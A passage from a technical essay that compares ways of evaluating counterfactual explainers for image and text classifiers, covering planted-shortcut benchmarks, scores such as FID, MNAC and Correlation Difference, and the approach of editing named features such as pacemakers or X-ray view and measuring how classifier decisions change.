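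- Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the importance of each component by removing it and running the trained model again, as described earlier. The reference answer then comes from the model, so it stays valid even if the model is poor. Their classifier for time series had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of only 0.63. The method comes from FunnyBirds, a benchmark that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023. Its training images include computer-drawn birds with missing parts, so that a bird without wings isn't strange to the network.
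- *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids training altogether and pairs each synthetic dataset with a neural network built by hand that solves it perfectly. The motivation is what statisticians call the Rashomon effect: many different models can fit the same data, so the data alone don't determine which features a trained model uses.
- Akhavan Rahnama prefers simple models whose workings people can read directly. In a logistic regression, for example, the contribution of a feature to the log odds is its weight times its value. He concedes that an explainer may do well on such models and still fail on the complicated ones for which people actually need it.

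The last two provide certainty about the model, but they don't use the kind of network that auditors have to deal with. For counterfactuals, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' approach looks like the better compromise because it keeps a trained network. The blame problem is therefore a reason to keep using planted data but measure what the network learned before grading any explainer. Planted data make that measurement much easier than real data do.

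### Real correlations are weaker and more numerous

Jeanneret and colleagues raised a different objection in their 2022 paper on DiME. In the usual test at the time, researchers selected portraits so that, for example, all the men were smiling and none of the women were, then checked whether the counterfactuals changed both attributes. Jeanneret and colleagues called this setup "quite extreme" and doubted that it reveals anything about real situations. It links only two attributes completely, while in the real CelebA labels many attributes correlate with smiling and with each other to varying degrees.

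The objection also applies to the scoring. To count which attributes a counterfactual changed, researchers use an oracle model trained on CelebA. This assumes that the attributes in the unmodified data are independent. If they aren't, the oracle may have learned to infer one attribute from another, and it will then count changes that didn't happen. Jeanneret and colleagues proposed their own measure, Correlation Difference, for use on unmodified data.

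Part of the objection no longer holds, because the four settings of *Bex* have up to ten correlated attributes and include a moderate correlation of 0.5, and Kumar and colleagues' dot is absent from about a fifth of the sick patients. Delzer and Bender report that earlier work on repairing classifiers also varied the strength of the planted correlation. But *Bex* uses drawn characters, and within each setting its correlated attributes all have the same correlation strength. The face and tissue tests behind the comparison above still use a single shortcut each, and on Camelyon17 that shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label.

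A defender of planted data could reply that its extreme correlations make the test easier. If the shortcut predicts the label almost perfectly, the network will probably rely on it heavily, which should make it easier to find. An explainer that fails this test would then have no chance with weaker and overlapping correlations.

This is a reasonable argument, but Bender and colleagues' figures don't fit it well. ACE flipped only 3.4% of the Square images. On ordinary portraits without a tag, it flipped a smile classifier in 99% of attempts, and 98% of those flips also held on the imitation. SCE, which was nearly perfect on Square, flipped the smile classifier in 81% of attempts, and 92.6% of those flips held. So a bad result on Square did not predict a bad result on portraits, at least for flipping the decision robustly. We can't tell whether ACE's flips showed what the smile classifier mainly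 relied on, because there is no dominant rate for ordinary portraits.

### What would show that rankings carry over

If rankings carried over from planted to real data, we would expect them to carry over between planted datasets too. The dominant rates allow a rough check. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the four explainers with the ResNet-18 classifiers, it is 0 between Square and the tagged faces, 0.6 between the tagged faces and Camelyon17, and 0.8 between Square and Camelyon17. Four explainers are too few for precise correlations, and the order of SCE and FastDiME on Camelyon17 depends on a difference of only 0.3 points. Still, these results give little support to the idea that one planted dataset can stand in for others.

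The results of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues for feature attribution support the same conclusion. Their similarity score is 1 for an explanation that exactly matches the reference answer. A simple method based on gradients (how fast the output changes with each input value) scored 0.98 on tabular data and 0.38 on silhouettes of birds. LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model around each input, did worst on the tabular data. A second measure tests whether an explanation separates relevant from irrelevant regions. On the silhouettes, LIME did best by this measure, but the gradient method did no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that such benchmarks should complement evaluations in real applications, not replace them.

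To get closer to real data, Kumar and colleagues used a second set of chest X-rays in which the shortcut was a real object. They selected images so that medical devices such as pacemakers appeared in 91% of the patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and in only 9% of the healthy ones. The result was similar to the one with the dots, with an SCLS score of 0.76 for the standard classifier and 0.22 for the Group-DRO one. The measurement is less reliable because the network that detects the devices is less accurate than the one that detects the dots (0.82 against 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Still, it suggests that a finding about planted dots can hold for real devices. However, this finding is about a difference between two classifiers explained with the same method, so it doesn't show that the best explainer for dots would be the best for pacemakers.

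A direct test would need real classifiers that researchers have shown to rely on a shortcut without using any explainer, for example by comparing the classifiers' accuracy on patients with and without a device. Researchers would rank the explainers on planted data, publish the ranking, and then see whether it predicts which explainers reveal the real shortcut. They would need more than four explainers. Four can be ordered in 24 ways, so two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time and put the same explainer first a quarter of the time. With six explainers, the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 720.

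An easier test would weaken the planted shortcut in steps. Starting from Square or the tagged faces at 98%, it would lower the correlation to 90%, 80% and 70%, then add further correlated features of different strengths, measuring at each step what the network relies on and how the explainers rank. If the ranking stayed the same throughout, it would be reasonable to expect the same ranking on unmodified portraits. If it already changed between 98% and 80%, a ranking at 98% would be of little use to someone auditing an ordinary classifier, though a bad failure at 98% might still reveal a fault in the explainer worth fixing.

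## The case for scoring explanations on real data without an answer

Since results on planted shortcuts may not carry over to ordinary photographs, some researchers evaluate explainers on ordinary photographs instead. Nobody knows the correct explanation there, so they measure properties that a good explanation should have and hope that several of these together can stand in for it. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) uses three such properties: validity, proximity (the result looks similar to the original) and sparsity (few attributes change). An explanation can have sparsity without proximity. For example, rotating a photograph by ninety degrees changes only one thing, but the result looks very different.

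This approach is attractive because it works on the classifiers people actually use and can score thousands of images without experts. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, recommend reporting scores for realism and validity together, because each has weaknesses that another may cover. So we need to know what each score measures and whether the scores do cover each other's weaknesses.

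### Realism and closeness

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception V3 turns each picture into a list of numbers. FID compares the lists for the originals with those for the counterfactuals, using the mean μ and covariance Σ of each group:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2}\right)$$

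A lower FID is better. FID compares groups of images, so it doesn't account for which counterfactual belongs to which original. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that a generator could score well by producing realistic pictures unrelated to the inputs.

FID also contains almost no information about the classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME without guidance, so that it only added noise to each portrait and cleaned it up again, without using the classifier. This flipped 8.6% of the decisions. These accidental counterfactuals were nearly as realistic as those from the full method, with an FID of 53.2 compared with 50.2 on the same number of images.

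FID also depends on the number of images. DiME's FID was 3.17 in the main comparison, about 20.5 on a small validation set, and 50.2 on only part of that set. This makes FID values from different papers hard to compare.

Closeness is easier to measure. Researchers add up pixel differences, or use face verification accuracy (FVA), the share of counterfactuals that a face-recognition network still matches to the same person. Neither measures whether the classifier relies on what changed. The example of the square and the background also showed how a distance can favour small features.

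Researchers usually compute these scores only on successful flips, which can make an explainer look better if it fails on difficult images. DiVE, the explainer by Rodríguez and colleagues, had a published FID of 29.4 and an FVA of 97.3% for a smile classifier. When Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed its counterfactuals, they found it had flipped only 44.6% of the decisions. With 100 optimisation steps it flipped 92.0%, but its FID rose to 36.8 and its FVA fell to 73.4%.

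Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the scores by applying them to three explainers. The first, proposed by Wachter and colleagues, follows the classifier's gradient and tends to make tiny changes that look like noise. The second adds guidance from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The third is their own generative method, which makes larger and more realistic changes.

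The experiments used three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CelebA-HQ contains high-quality celebrity portraits, which the classifier sorted by whether the person wears make-up. FakeMNIST contains the MNIST digits with random new labels, which are encoded in a few coloured pixels in the top left corner, so a correct explanation should change those pixels and leave the digit unchanged.

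| Score | Dataset | Gradient | Autoencoder | Generative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance (lower is better) | FakeMNIST | 11.6 | 47.4 | **6.8** |
| | MNIST | **16.1** | 42.8 | 99.2 |
| | CelebA-HQ | **147** | 344 | 684 |
| FID variant (lower is better) | FakeMNIST | 252.5 | 310.0 | **0.1** |
| | MNIST | **50.2** | 308.4 | 90.7 |
| | CelebA-HQ | 205.6 | 484.1 | **98.4** |
| Oracle score (higher is better) | FakeMNIST | 88.3% | 55.5% | **100.0%** |
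| | MNIST | 73.4% | 37.7% | **93.1%** |
| | CelebA-HQ | 82.8% | 32.8% | **89.9%** |

On FakeMNIST, all the scores favour the generative method, which changes only the corner. On MNIST, the distance and the FID variant favour the gradient method, although people struggle to recognise the intended digit in its pictures. On CelebA-HQ, the distance still favours the gradient method, but the FID variant does not.

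Two other scores, IM1 and IM2, use autoencoders to measure whether a counterfactual resembles the target class. They also work on FakeMNIST but hardly distinguish the three explainers on CelebA-HQ, where IM1 ranges only from 0.98 to 1.03. In one MNIST example, an almost completely black image got a better IM2 score than a legible eight.

These results show that a score can work on one dataset and fail on another. But on MNIST and CelebA-HQ, a counterfactual counted as good if it looked right to a person, because there was no other standard. The tests therefore show which scores agree with human judgement, which isn't the same as agreeing with the classifier. The generative method also explained a different classifier from the other two methods, since it uses one network both to classify and to generate.

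### Checking with a second network

The oracle score in the table is one of two that Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed as a defence against tiny adversarial changes. They train a second classifier, the oracle o, and measure how often it assigns a counterfactual c to the same class as the original classifier f:

$$\text{Oracle score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[f(c) = o(c)\right]$$

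C is the set of successful counterfactuals. As with the non-adversarial rate, the assumption is that adversarial changes won't work on another network. The scores are sensitive to technical details. When the group rescaled the MNIST pixels from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and retrained the oracle on them, the gradient method's score for the same counterfactuals fell from 73% to 48%.

A more basic difficulty is that the score's meaning depends on what the oracle has learned. The smile classifier, for example, responds only to a copyright tag. An oracle trained on the same tagged portraits has probably learned to use the tag as well, so it will agree with the classifier when an explainer changes only the tag. An oracle trained on portraits without tags will disagree, but will agree if the counterfactual also changes the mouth. The score then tests the person's real class, as the labels "true" and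 "false" do, and is higher for the misleading explanation, the one that changes the mouth.

Still, some evidence suggests that checking flips on a second network is more informative than only counting them. In Bender and colleagues' comparison with planted shortcuts, the rank correlation between the non-adversarial rate and the dominant rate is 0.8 on Square, 0 on the tagged faces and 0.8 on Camelyon17. For the flip rate, the correlations are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.8. This evidence is weak because the comparison covers only four explainers.

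The other proposal is the label variation score (LVS), for datasets with several labels per image. For each label l, the researchers train a separate classifier o_l and measure how much its output differs between the original x and the counterfactual x':

$$\text{LVS}_l = \text{average over } x \text{ of } d_{JS}\left[o_l(x),\, o_l(x')\right]$$

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If an explainer adds make-up to a face, the score for "lipstick" should go up because lipstick is a kind of make-up, while the score for "smiling" should stay low. The generative method's scores roughly followed this pattern on CelebA-HQ.

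This gives more detail than a single number, but the blame problem remains. A high score for "smiling" could mean that the explainer changed the mouth needlessly, or that the make-up classifier uses the mouth. Hvilshøj and colleagues use the score both to compare explainers and to look for biases in classifiers, but it can't do both at once without further evidence.

### Counting the attributes that change

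The standard measure of sparsity for faces is the mean number of attributes changed, or MNAC. An oracle model trained on CelebA's 40 attributes labels the original and the counterfactual, and MNAC is the average number of labels that differ. For the smile classifier, Jeanneret and colleagues reported 3.72 for DiME and 4.63 for DiVE with 100 steps. By the usual reading, DiME is better because it changes fewer attributes.

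They then argued against this reading of their own result. Suppose a smile classifier relies on the mouth, lipstick and high cheekbones. One explainer reveals all three and gets an MNAC of 3. Another can only edit the mouth and gets an MNAC of 1. The second explainer gets the better score because it does not reveal the lipstick and cheekbone shortcuts.

Rodríguez and colleagues had a similar complaint about explainers in general. They call a counterfactual trivial if it only exaggerates or removes the attribute that the classifier is supposed to recognise, because such a change doesn't help anyone find an unwanted bias. One variant of DiVE therefore divides the generator's internal variables into groups and searches each group separately, so that it doesn't find only obvious changes, such as a change to the smile when explaining a smile classifier. This is a sensible way to search for shortcuts,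 but it conflicts with scoring explainers higher for changing fewer attributes.

As a remedy, Jeanneret and colleagues proposed Correlation Difference (CD). Let q be the attribute that the classifier predicts and a any attribute. For each successful counterfactual, they record whether the oracle sees a appear (+1), disappear (−1) or stay the same (0). They correlate these changes with the changes in q, which gives c^M_qa, and compare the result with the correlation c_qa between the two attributes in the dataset's labels:

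$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \left| c_{qa} - c^M_{qa} \right|$$

A low CD means that attributes change together in the explanations about as much as they occur together in the data. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE with 100 steps scored 2.36, a difference of about 0.0015 per attribute over 40 attributes. Jeanneret and colleagues concluded that MNAC had misleadingly made their own method, DiME, look superior.

However, CD assumes that a classifier uses attributes to the extent that they correlate with the label, which may not be true. Suppose smiling and lipstick have a correlation of 0.4 in the labels, but the classifier uses only the mouth. Two explainers each produce 100 counterfactuals, 50 that add a smile and 50 that remove one.

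| Explainer | Changes to the lipstick | Correlation with the changes in smiling | Amount added to CD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | Adds it to 8 of the 50 new smiles, removes it from 8 of the other 50 | √(8/50) = 0.4 | 0 |

(A's correlation is undefined because the lipstick never changes, but 0 is the natural value to use.) Explainer A is completely right about the classifier but scores worse than Explainer B, which makes 16 changes that do nothing and gets a perfect score.

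The formula doesn't include what the classifier relies on, so two classifiers trained on the same data have the same target. In Kumar and colleagues' chest X-rays, a realistic case, the correlation between the dot and pneumonia is about 0.69, based on their image counts. An accurate explainer for their Group-DRO classifier would rarely change the dot, and this alone would raise CD by up to 0.69. CD is therefore a better measure of whether an explainer reproduces the correlations in the data than of whether it describes the classifier.

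### Feeding counterfactuals to other classifiers

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, found real cases of this mismatch. Their method generates counterfactuals for one classifier and feeds them to others. If a counterfactual that makes a nose less "pointy" also lowers the output of a classifier for arched eyebrows, the two classifiers probably share features, and someone should check whether those features are relevant to both.

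To make a counterfactual, they encode the picture with an autoencoder and move the encoded version in the direction that lowers the classifier's output. They increase the size of the step until the output has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise, then decode the result. For a base classifier f_b and another classifier f_1, they compute

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x)}$$

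where x is the picture after encoding and decoding without any change. A value of 1 means that both outputs moved by the same amount, 0 that the second didn't react, and −1 that it moved by the same amount in the opposite direction. Cohen and colleagues preferred this to a correlation because correlations were sometimes high even when the second output had barely moved. CD has a similar weakness. In the example above, explainer B changed the lipstick in only 16% of the pictures and still reached a correlation of 0.4.

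They applied the method to publicly available CelebA classifiers. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but their relative change was low, which suggests the classifier wasn't relying on that correlation. For "pointy nose" and "smiling", the correlation was weak but the relative change was high. If these measurements are right, the label correlations that CD uses as its target can overstate or understate how strongly a classifier links two attributes.

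Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier with a known bias, which they built by adding 0.3 times the output of the arched-eyebrows classifier to that of the smile classifier. For one image, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the biased one. The method found the bias, but 0.97 overstates its size. Because the arched-eyebrows output has a weight of 0.3, it accounts for only 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29%, of the change in the biased classifier's output. A high relative change shows that a feature changed along with the decision, but not that the feature was the main cause.

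The more convincing evidence comes from classifiers that other researchers had tried to make less reliant on shortcuts. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background is correlated with the type of bird by design. Classifiers for blond hair often pick up a link with gender. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy on test images where these links were reversed, which reveals reliance on a shortcut without using any explanation. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier:

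| Task and possible shortcut | Training method | Relative change | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird, water background | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| | Group-DRO | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| | Just Train Twice | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair, "male" | Ordinary | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| | Group-DRO | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Blond hair, "male" (separate experiment) | Ordinary | −0.081 | 0.77 |
| | FLAC, weaker setting | −0.039 | 0.93 |
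| | FLAC, stronger setting | −0.051 | 0.92 |

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that the classifier got wrong in a first round of training, and FLAC discourages a classifier from encoding a sensitive attribute. Within each experiment, the further the relative change was from 0, the lower the AUC. If relative change and AUC were unrelated, all three orderings would match by chance one time in 72 (1/6 × 1/2 × 1/6). This assumes the experiments are independent, and the two FLAC settings are too close to separate reliably. Even so, this score has better support than any of the others, because an independent measurement confirms the result. The evidence is about differences between classifiers, though, and Cohen and colleagues used only one explainer.

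The method can fail in several ways, most of which they describe themselves:

- **Both classifiers may use the same shortcut.** If a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both react to beaches, they will appear aligned although neither counterfactual has anything to do with chickens. Using several classifiers for the same concept, trained on different datasets, would help.
- **The second classifier may not recognise what its name says.** If a "beach" classifier really looks for cows, it won't react when the background changes, and the shortcut will go unnoticed.
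- **The autoencoder may be unable to change the relevant feature.** The one used for Waterbirds had difficulty modifying birds at all.

The face classifiers also share every layer except the last. A quirk in the shared layers could therefore change several classifiers' outputs at once, so agreement between these classifiers is weaker evidence than agreement between separately trained networks.

### Connection to the training data

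Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) proposed a different kind of test in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They were worried about regions where a classifier has seen no training examples and makes arbitrary decisions. A random forest, for example, may predict "red" in a small pocket inside a "blue" region, even though the pocket contains no red training examples. A search for the nearest point with a different prediction can easily end up there.

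They call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same predicted class and the classifier's decision never changes along that path. In practice they approximate the path with a chain of closely spaced points. To see how common the problem is, they filled the neighbourhood of each test case with random points, ran the classifier on them, and looked for clusters that no such chain connected to a training example.

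Between 29% and 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. The 81% was for data on criminal recidivism, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Laugel and colleagues then ran three explainers on the test cases with a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals the explainers produced were justified.

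This score has a more precise meaning than most scores that don't need a known answer. But a justified counterfactual can still be misleading about what the classifier relies on. The invented classifier f = 0.2s + 0.8b − 0.5 has a single straight boundary, so it has no pockets. As long as the training data contain a correctly classified example of each class, every counterfactual is justified, whether it changes the square or the background. The same would be true of a logistic regression that relied entirely on a shortcut. An unjustified counterfactual still changes the classifier's prediction, even if it is of little use to the person who receives it.

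The test also seems unlikely to work on images. Laugel and colleagues designed it for data with few features, because filling a neighbourhood with random points is impractical when each image has thousands of pixels. They mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples satisfy the definition.

### Whether the scores agree

If the scores measured the same quality, they should mostly agree. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested this in *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026) for plausibility, meaning whether a counterfactual looks like real data. They ran five explainers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, using nine network architectures and every possible target class.

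They compared three measures. The first was IM1. The second, which they call implausibility although higher values are better, was the average structural similarity between a counterfactual and training images of the target class. The third was Moran's I, a statistic from geography that is close to 1 if neighbouring pixels have similar values and close to 0 if the values are random. It can detect patterns such as a checkerboard that an explainer has left in the corner of a digit.

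The rank correlation between IM1 and the similarity measure was 0.014 on MNIST and −0.066 on CIFAR-10. Lower is better for IM1, so agreement would have produced strongly negative correlations. Moran's I and the similarity measure agreed slightly more, with correlations of 0.262 and 0.17. On both datasets, an explainer that uses prototypes of each class had the best average IM1 and the worst average on both other measures. A paper that reported only IM1 could have presented this explainer as the most plausible of the five.

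Even the flip rate depended on whether it was counted per attempt or per image, a choice that papers often don't discuss. On MNIST, an explainer called PIECE reached the requested class in 27% of attempts, but for 79% of the images it reached at least one of the nine other classes. Kareem and colleagues found no clear winner among the explainers. They say the main challenge in measuring faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model does, is the lack of ground truth.

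Different scores don't have to agree if they measure different things, and the position only requires that they be informative together. The broadest recent attempt to use several together is Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark with 18 tabular datasets and 14 explainers. It fixes the data splits, the preprocessing and the models, which removes many of the inconsistencies that make papers hard to compare. It measures four properties:

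| Property in CEL | How the benchmark measures it | What it shows about the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | Whether the model gives the desired output | That the changes together have an effect |
| Proximity | Distance from the original | Nothing |
| Sparsity | Share of features changed | Nothing |
| Plausibility | Likelihood under a separate model of the data | Little: only the model's predicted labels enter it |

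No explainer was best at everything. CADEX generated the closest counterfactuals and DiCE changed the fewest features, while PPCEF and CCHVAE produced more plausible counterfactuals. Furman and colleagues conclude that people should choose according to their application. But the benchmark has no score for whether the changed features are those the model relies on, so it doesn't measure correctness in the sense that matters to someone checking a model for shortcuts.

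It could have done so for part of its experiments, because one of its two classifiers was a logistic regression. The weights of a logistic regression show how much each feature contributes, so changing a feature whose weight is almost zero can't have helped to flip the decision. Counting such changes would have given at least a partial score for correctness, without any new data.

Scores can also favour explainers that optimise them. Stefanowski notes that evaluation criteria often appear in an explainer's loss function. Jeanneret and colleagues say that they added a term to DiME to improve its pixel distance. In CEL, the plausibility score comes from a normalising flow, a type of model that estimates how likely a data point is. PPCEF also uses a flow to keep its counterfactuals plausible, and two of the people behind CEL helped develop PPCEF. PPCEF's good result may be deserved, but it does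 not come from an independent test.

Combining scores can nevertheless achieve something that no single score does. Consider once more the classifier that responds only to the tag:

| What the explainer changed | Distance | Second network that also uses the tag | Second network that ignores the tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tag only (accurate) | Small | Agrees | Disagrees |
| The tag and the mouth (misleading) | Larger | Agrees | Agrees |
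| Faint, scattered pixels (adversarial) | Smallest | Usually disagrees | Usually disagrees |

If the second network also uses the tag, the combination works well, because the second network excludes most of the noise and the smallest change among the remaining explanations is the accurate one. If the second network ignores the tag, only the misleading explanation passes. If the shortcut is a large background instead of a small tag, even a second network that uses it may not be enough, because changing the wrong feature can give a smaller distance. To know whether to trust the combined scores, an auditor would therefore need to know how large the shortcut is and whether the second network uses it too. The auditor can check this only for a shortcut that someone already suspects.

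## The case for changing a named feature and measuring the response

If the combined scores are useful only for a shortcut that someone already suspects, an auditor may as well test the suspicion directly. The auditor names the feature, changes only that feature in many images, and counts how often the classifier's decision changes, which doesn't require an explainer to find the features that matter.

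### The change rate

The share of decisions that change is the change rate. For n images, let c be the classifier's decision and let x_i^s be image x_i after someone has changed feature s:

$$\text{change rate}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[c(x_i^{s}) \neq c(x_i)\right]$$

To test a named feature, an auditor chooses the change in advance and learns from whether the decision flips. A counterfactual explainer instead searches for a flip, and the auditor learns from what changed. If the explainer finds no flip, the explainer may be at fault, but if a named change was actually made and flips almost no decisions, the result is evidence about the classifier.

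Suppose that in the invented classifier f = 0.2s + 0.8b − 0.5, the brightness of the square (s) and of the background (b) vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An auditor replaces one brightness at a time with its mirror image, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. Mirroring the background flips 87.5% of the decisions, and mirroring the square flips 12.5%. These rates rank the background above the square, as the weights in the formula do, whereas the explainer that minimised the average change per pixel darkened only the square.

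However, the size of the change matters. Darkening the background by 0.1 flips only 10% of the decisions, fewer than mirroring the square does. An auditor can therefore compare the change rates of two features only if the changes are similar in size. This is less of a problem for features that are either present or absent, such as a pacemaker.

### Adding and removing pacemakers

Weng, Pegios and colleagues applied this idea to medical images in their 2024 paper *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. The paper introduced FastDiME, which appeared earlier as an explainer and is used here to edit images. To remove a pacemaker from a chest X-ray, Weng and colleagues train a separate network to recognise pacemakers, and FastDiME changes the image until this network no longer detects one. In the second half of the process, FastDiME also restores the original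 image wherever it has changed little, which keeps the edit local. The researchers then run the disease classifier under test on both versions and compare its outputs.

The edit doesn't use the disease classifier. This is an advantage over an ordinary counterfactual search, which follows the classifier's output and can end up in one of its small irregular dips.

Speed also matters because measuring a response requires many edited images. DiME generates a clean image at every step, while FastDiME uses a quick estimate of that image instead. This reduced the time for 1,000 portraits from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

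To test the method, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut was unrelated to the label. They measured the average change in the classifier's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, after adding or removing the shortcut:

| Task and possible shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
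| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

This isn't quite the change rate, because a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as 0.40 here without changing the decision, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as only 0.02 but does change it.

In all four tasks, the response grew with the planted correlation, so the method can rank classifiers by how much they rely on a suspected feature. But no single threshold works for every feature. The response was 0.13 for a classifier trained on a perfect correlation with chest drains, and 0.14 for one trained with no correlation between smiles and age. An auditor with a single classifier would need to know how large the response is for a classifier that has no reason to use the feature.

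The direction of the change helps distinguish a real response from noise. For the classifier trained on balanced pacemaker data, the changes nearly cancelled out, averaging −0.01 for images with a pacemaker and −0.02 for those without. Most of its response of 0.12 was therefore probably noise, some of it from the editing. For the classifier trained on a perfect correlation, removing the pacemaker lowered the confidence by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26.

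A response can understate how much a classifier relies on a feature, as the chest drain results show. With a perfect correlation, adding a drain raised the classifier's confidence by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Yet the classifier's AUC fell from 0.98 on images with the same correlation to 0.65 on balanced images. The AUC fell by the same amount for smiles, where the response was 0.32. Removing drains may have had a small effect because FastDiME did not remove them completely.

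Comparing accuracy across groups can reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but Weng and colleagues argue that it can't separate features that occur together. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have text markers, accuracy would fall on balanced images whichever of the two the classifier used. Editing an image to remove only the pacemaker would show whether the classifier used it. Editing also works on new images without a recorded diagnosis.

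### Ten levels of bias in chest X-rays

Xing, Rasal and colleagues measured the change rate itself in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (September 2026). They trained RadCF, a generator that can change the view of a chest X-ray. Patients stand for a PA view, and hospitals often use an AP view for patients too ill to stand. The suspected shortcut was that a classifier for pleural effusion might use the view instead of the fluid.

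Researchers drew ten training sets of roughly 5,000 to 6,000 images each from NIH-14, a public collection of chest X-rays. They selected the images aiming for 50% of the effusion cases to have a PA view in the first set and 95% in the last. They trained classifiers on each set, used RadCF to switch the view of every test image, and counted how many of the classifiers' decisions changed.

The change rate rose from 11% at the lowest level to 47% at the highest. The rank correlation between bias and change rate was 0.94. A rise at every level would have given 1, so a few neighbouring levels were probably out of order, although Xing and colleagues call the rise monotonic. As a control, they flipped, slightly distorted or recoloured the original images without changing the view. The share of decisions this changed stayed flat across the ten levels, which suggests that the biased classifiers weren't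 simply more sensitive to any disturbance.

This control didn't involve the generator, though. It would be useful to regenerate each image with its view *unchanged* and count how many decisions change anyway.

A second experiment repeated the measurement at three levels:

| Intended share of effusion cases with a PA view | Effusion among AP images | Effusion among PA images | Change rate | AUC on real images |
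| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 7.0% | 0.84 |
| 75% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 25.3% | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 81.0% | 59.3% | 0.70 |

The pattern is the same as in the first experiment, but the individual values differ noticeably. At the highest level, the change rate also had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across the five classifiers that Xing and colleagues trained on different parts of the data. A single change rate is therefore a rough measurement. Even the set with the least bias has some correlation, because effusion is almost twice as common among its PA images.

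Xing and colleagues argue that the change rate detects what accuracy misses, because the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 in the first experiment. This is only partly convincing. In the most biased training set, 664 of the 695 effusion cases have a PA view and 5,053 of the 5,209 other images have an AP view. If the test images had the same correlation, using the view alone would give an AUC of about 0.96. The classifiers' AUC fell as the bias grew, so the correlation was probably much weaker in the test images, and in that case the AUC did give some warning. But someone with only one classifier and an AUC of 0.72 might just think that effusion is hard to detect, because the AUC alone wouldn't show that the classifier was relying on the view.

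The change rate was more clearly useful for comparing attempts to reduce the bias. At the highest level, it was 46.8% after Xing and colleagues duplicated images with rare combinations of view and diagnosis, 65.5% after they cropped, rotated and recoloured images at random, and 11.5% after they added view-switched images to the training data. The AUC on real images was between 0.70 and 0.73 in every case, including for the untreated classifier. The team measured the change rate with a different version of RadCF from the one that made the training images, so that a classifier couldn't do well just by adapting to one generator's edits, though the two versions may still share some quirks.

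### Text, where people can make the edits

A person can rewrite a sentence to change only one feature, whereas no one can photograph the same patient with only one feature changed. The rewritten sentence is ordinary text without a generator's artefacts, so running the classifier on both versions measures its response to a real change.

*CEBaB*, a dataset that Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published in 2022, applies this approach to restaurant reviews. People rewrote short reviews to change what each one said about one aspect of the visit, such as the food or the service. The difference between a sentiment classifier's outputs for the two versions is its actual response to the rewrite. Researchers can check whether an explanation method predicts this response, which they can't do for a photograph. However, the response may partly reflect other changes, since a person who turns praise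 into a complaint may also change the tone or length of the review.

Human edits are expensive, and someone has to choose which features to change. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both the choice of features and the editing. They worked mainly with classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, so a classifier trained on MNLI might use the word as a shortcut.

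A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as code that returns true or false for any text. A program runs the code on the training data and keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label both there and in data set aside for checking. Two tests of the classifier follow.

Ravuru and Srivastava pick out real counterexamples, such as sentence pairs that contain "never" but aren't contradictions, so no sentences need editing. If the classifier predicts "contradiction" for these pairs more often than for pairs without the word, it may be relying on the word. This screening takes little effort, but it can't establish that the word causes the predictions, because sentences with "never" may differ from the others in many ways.

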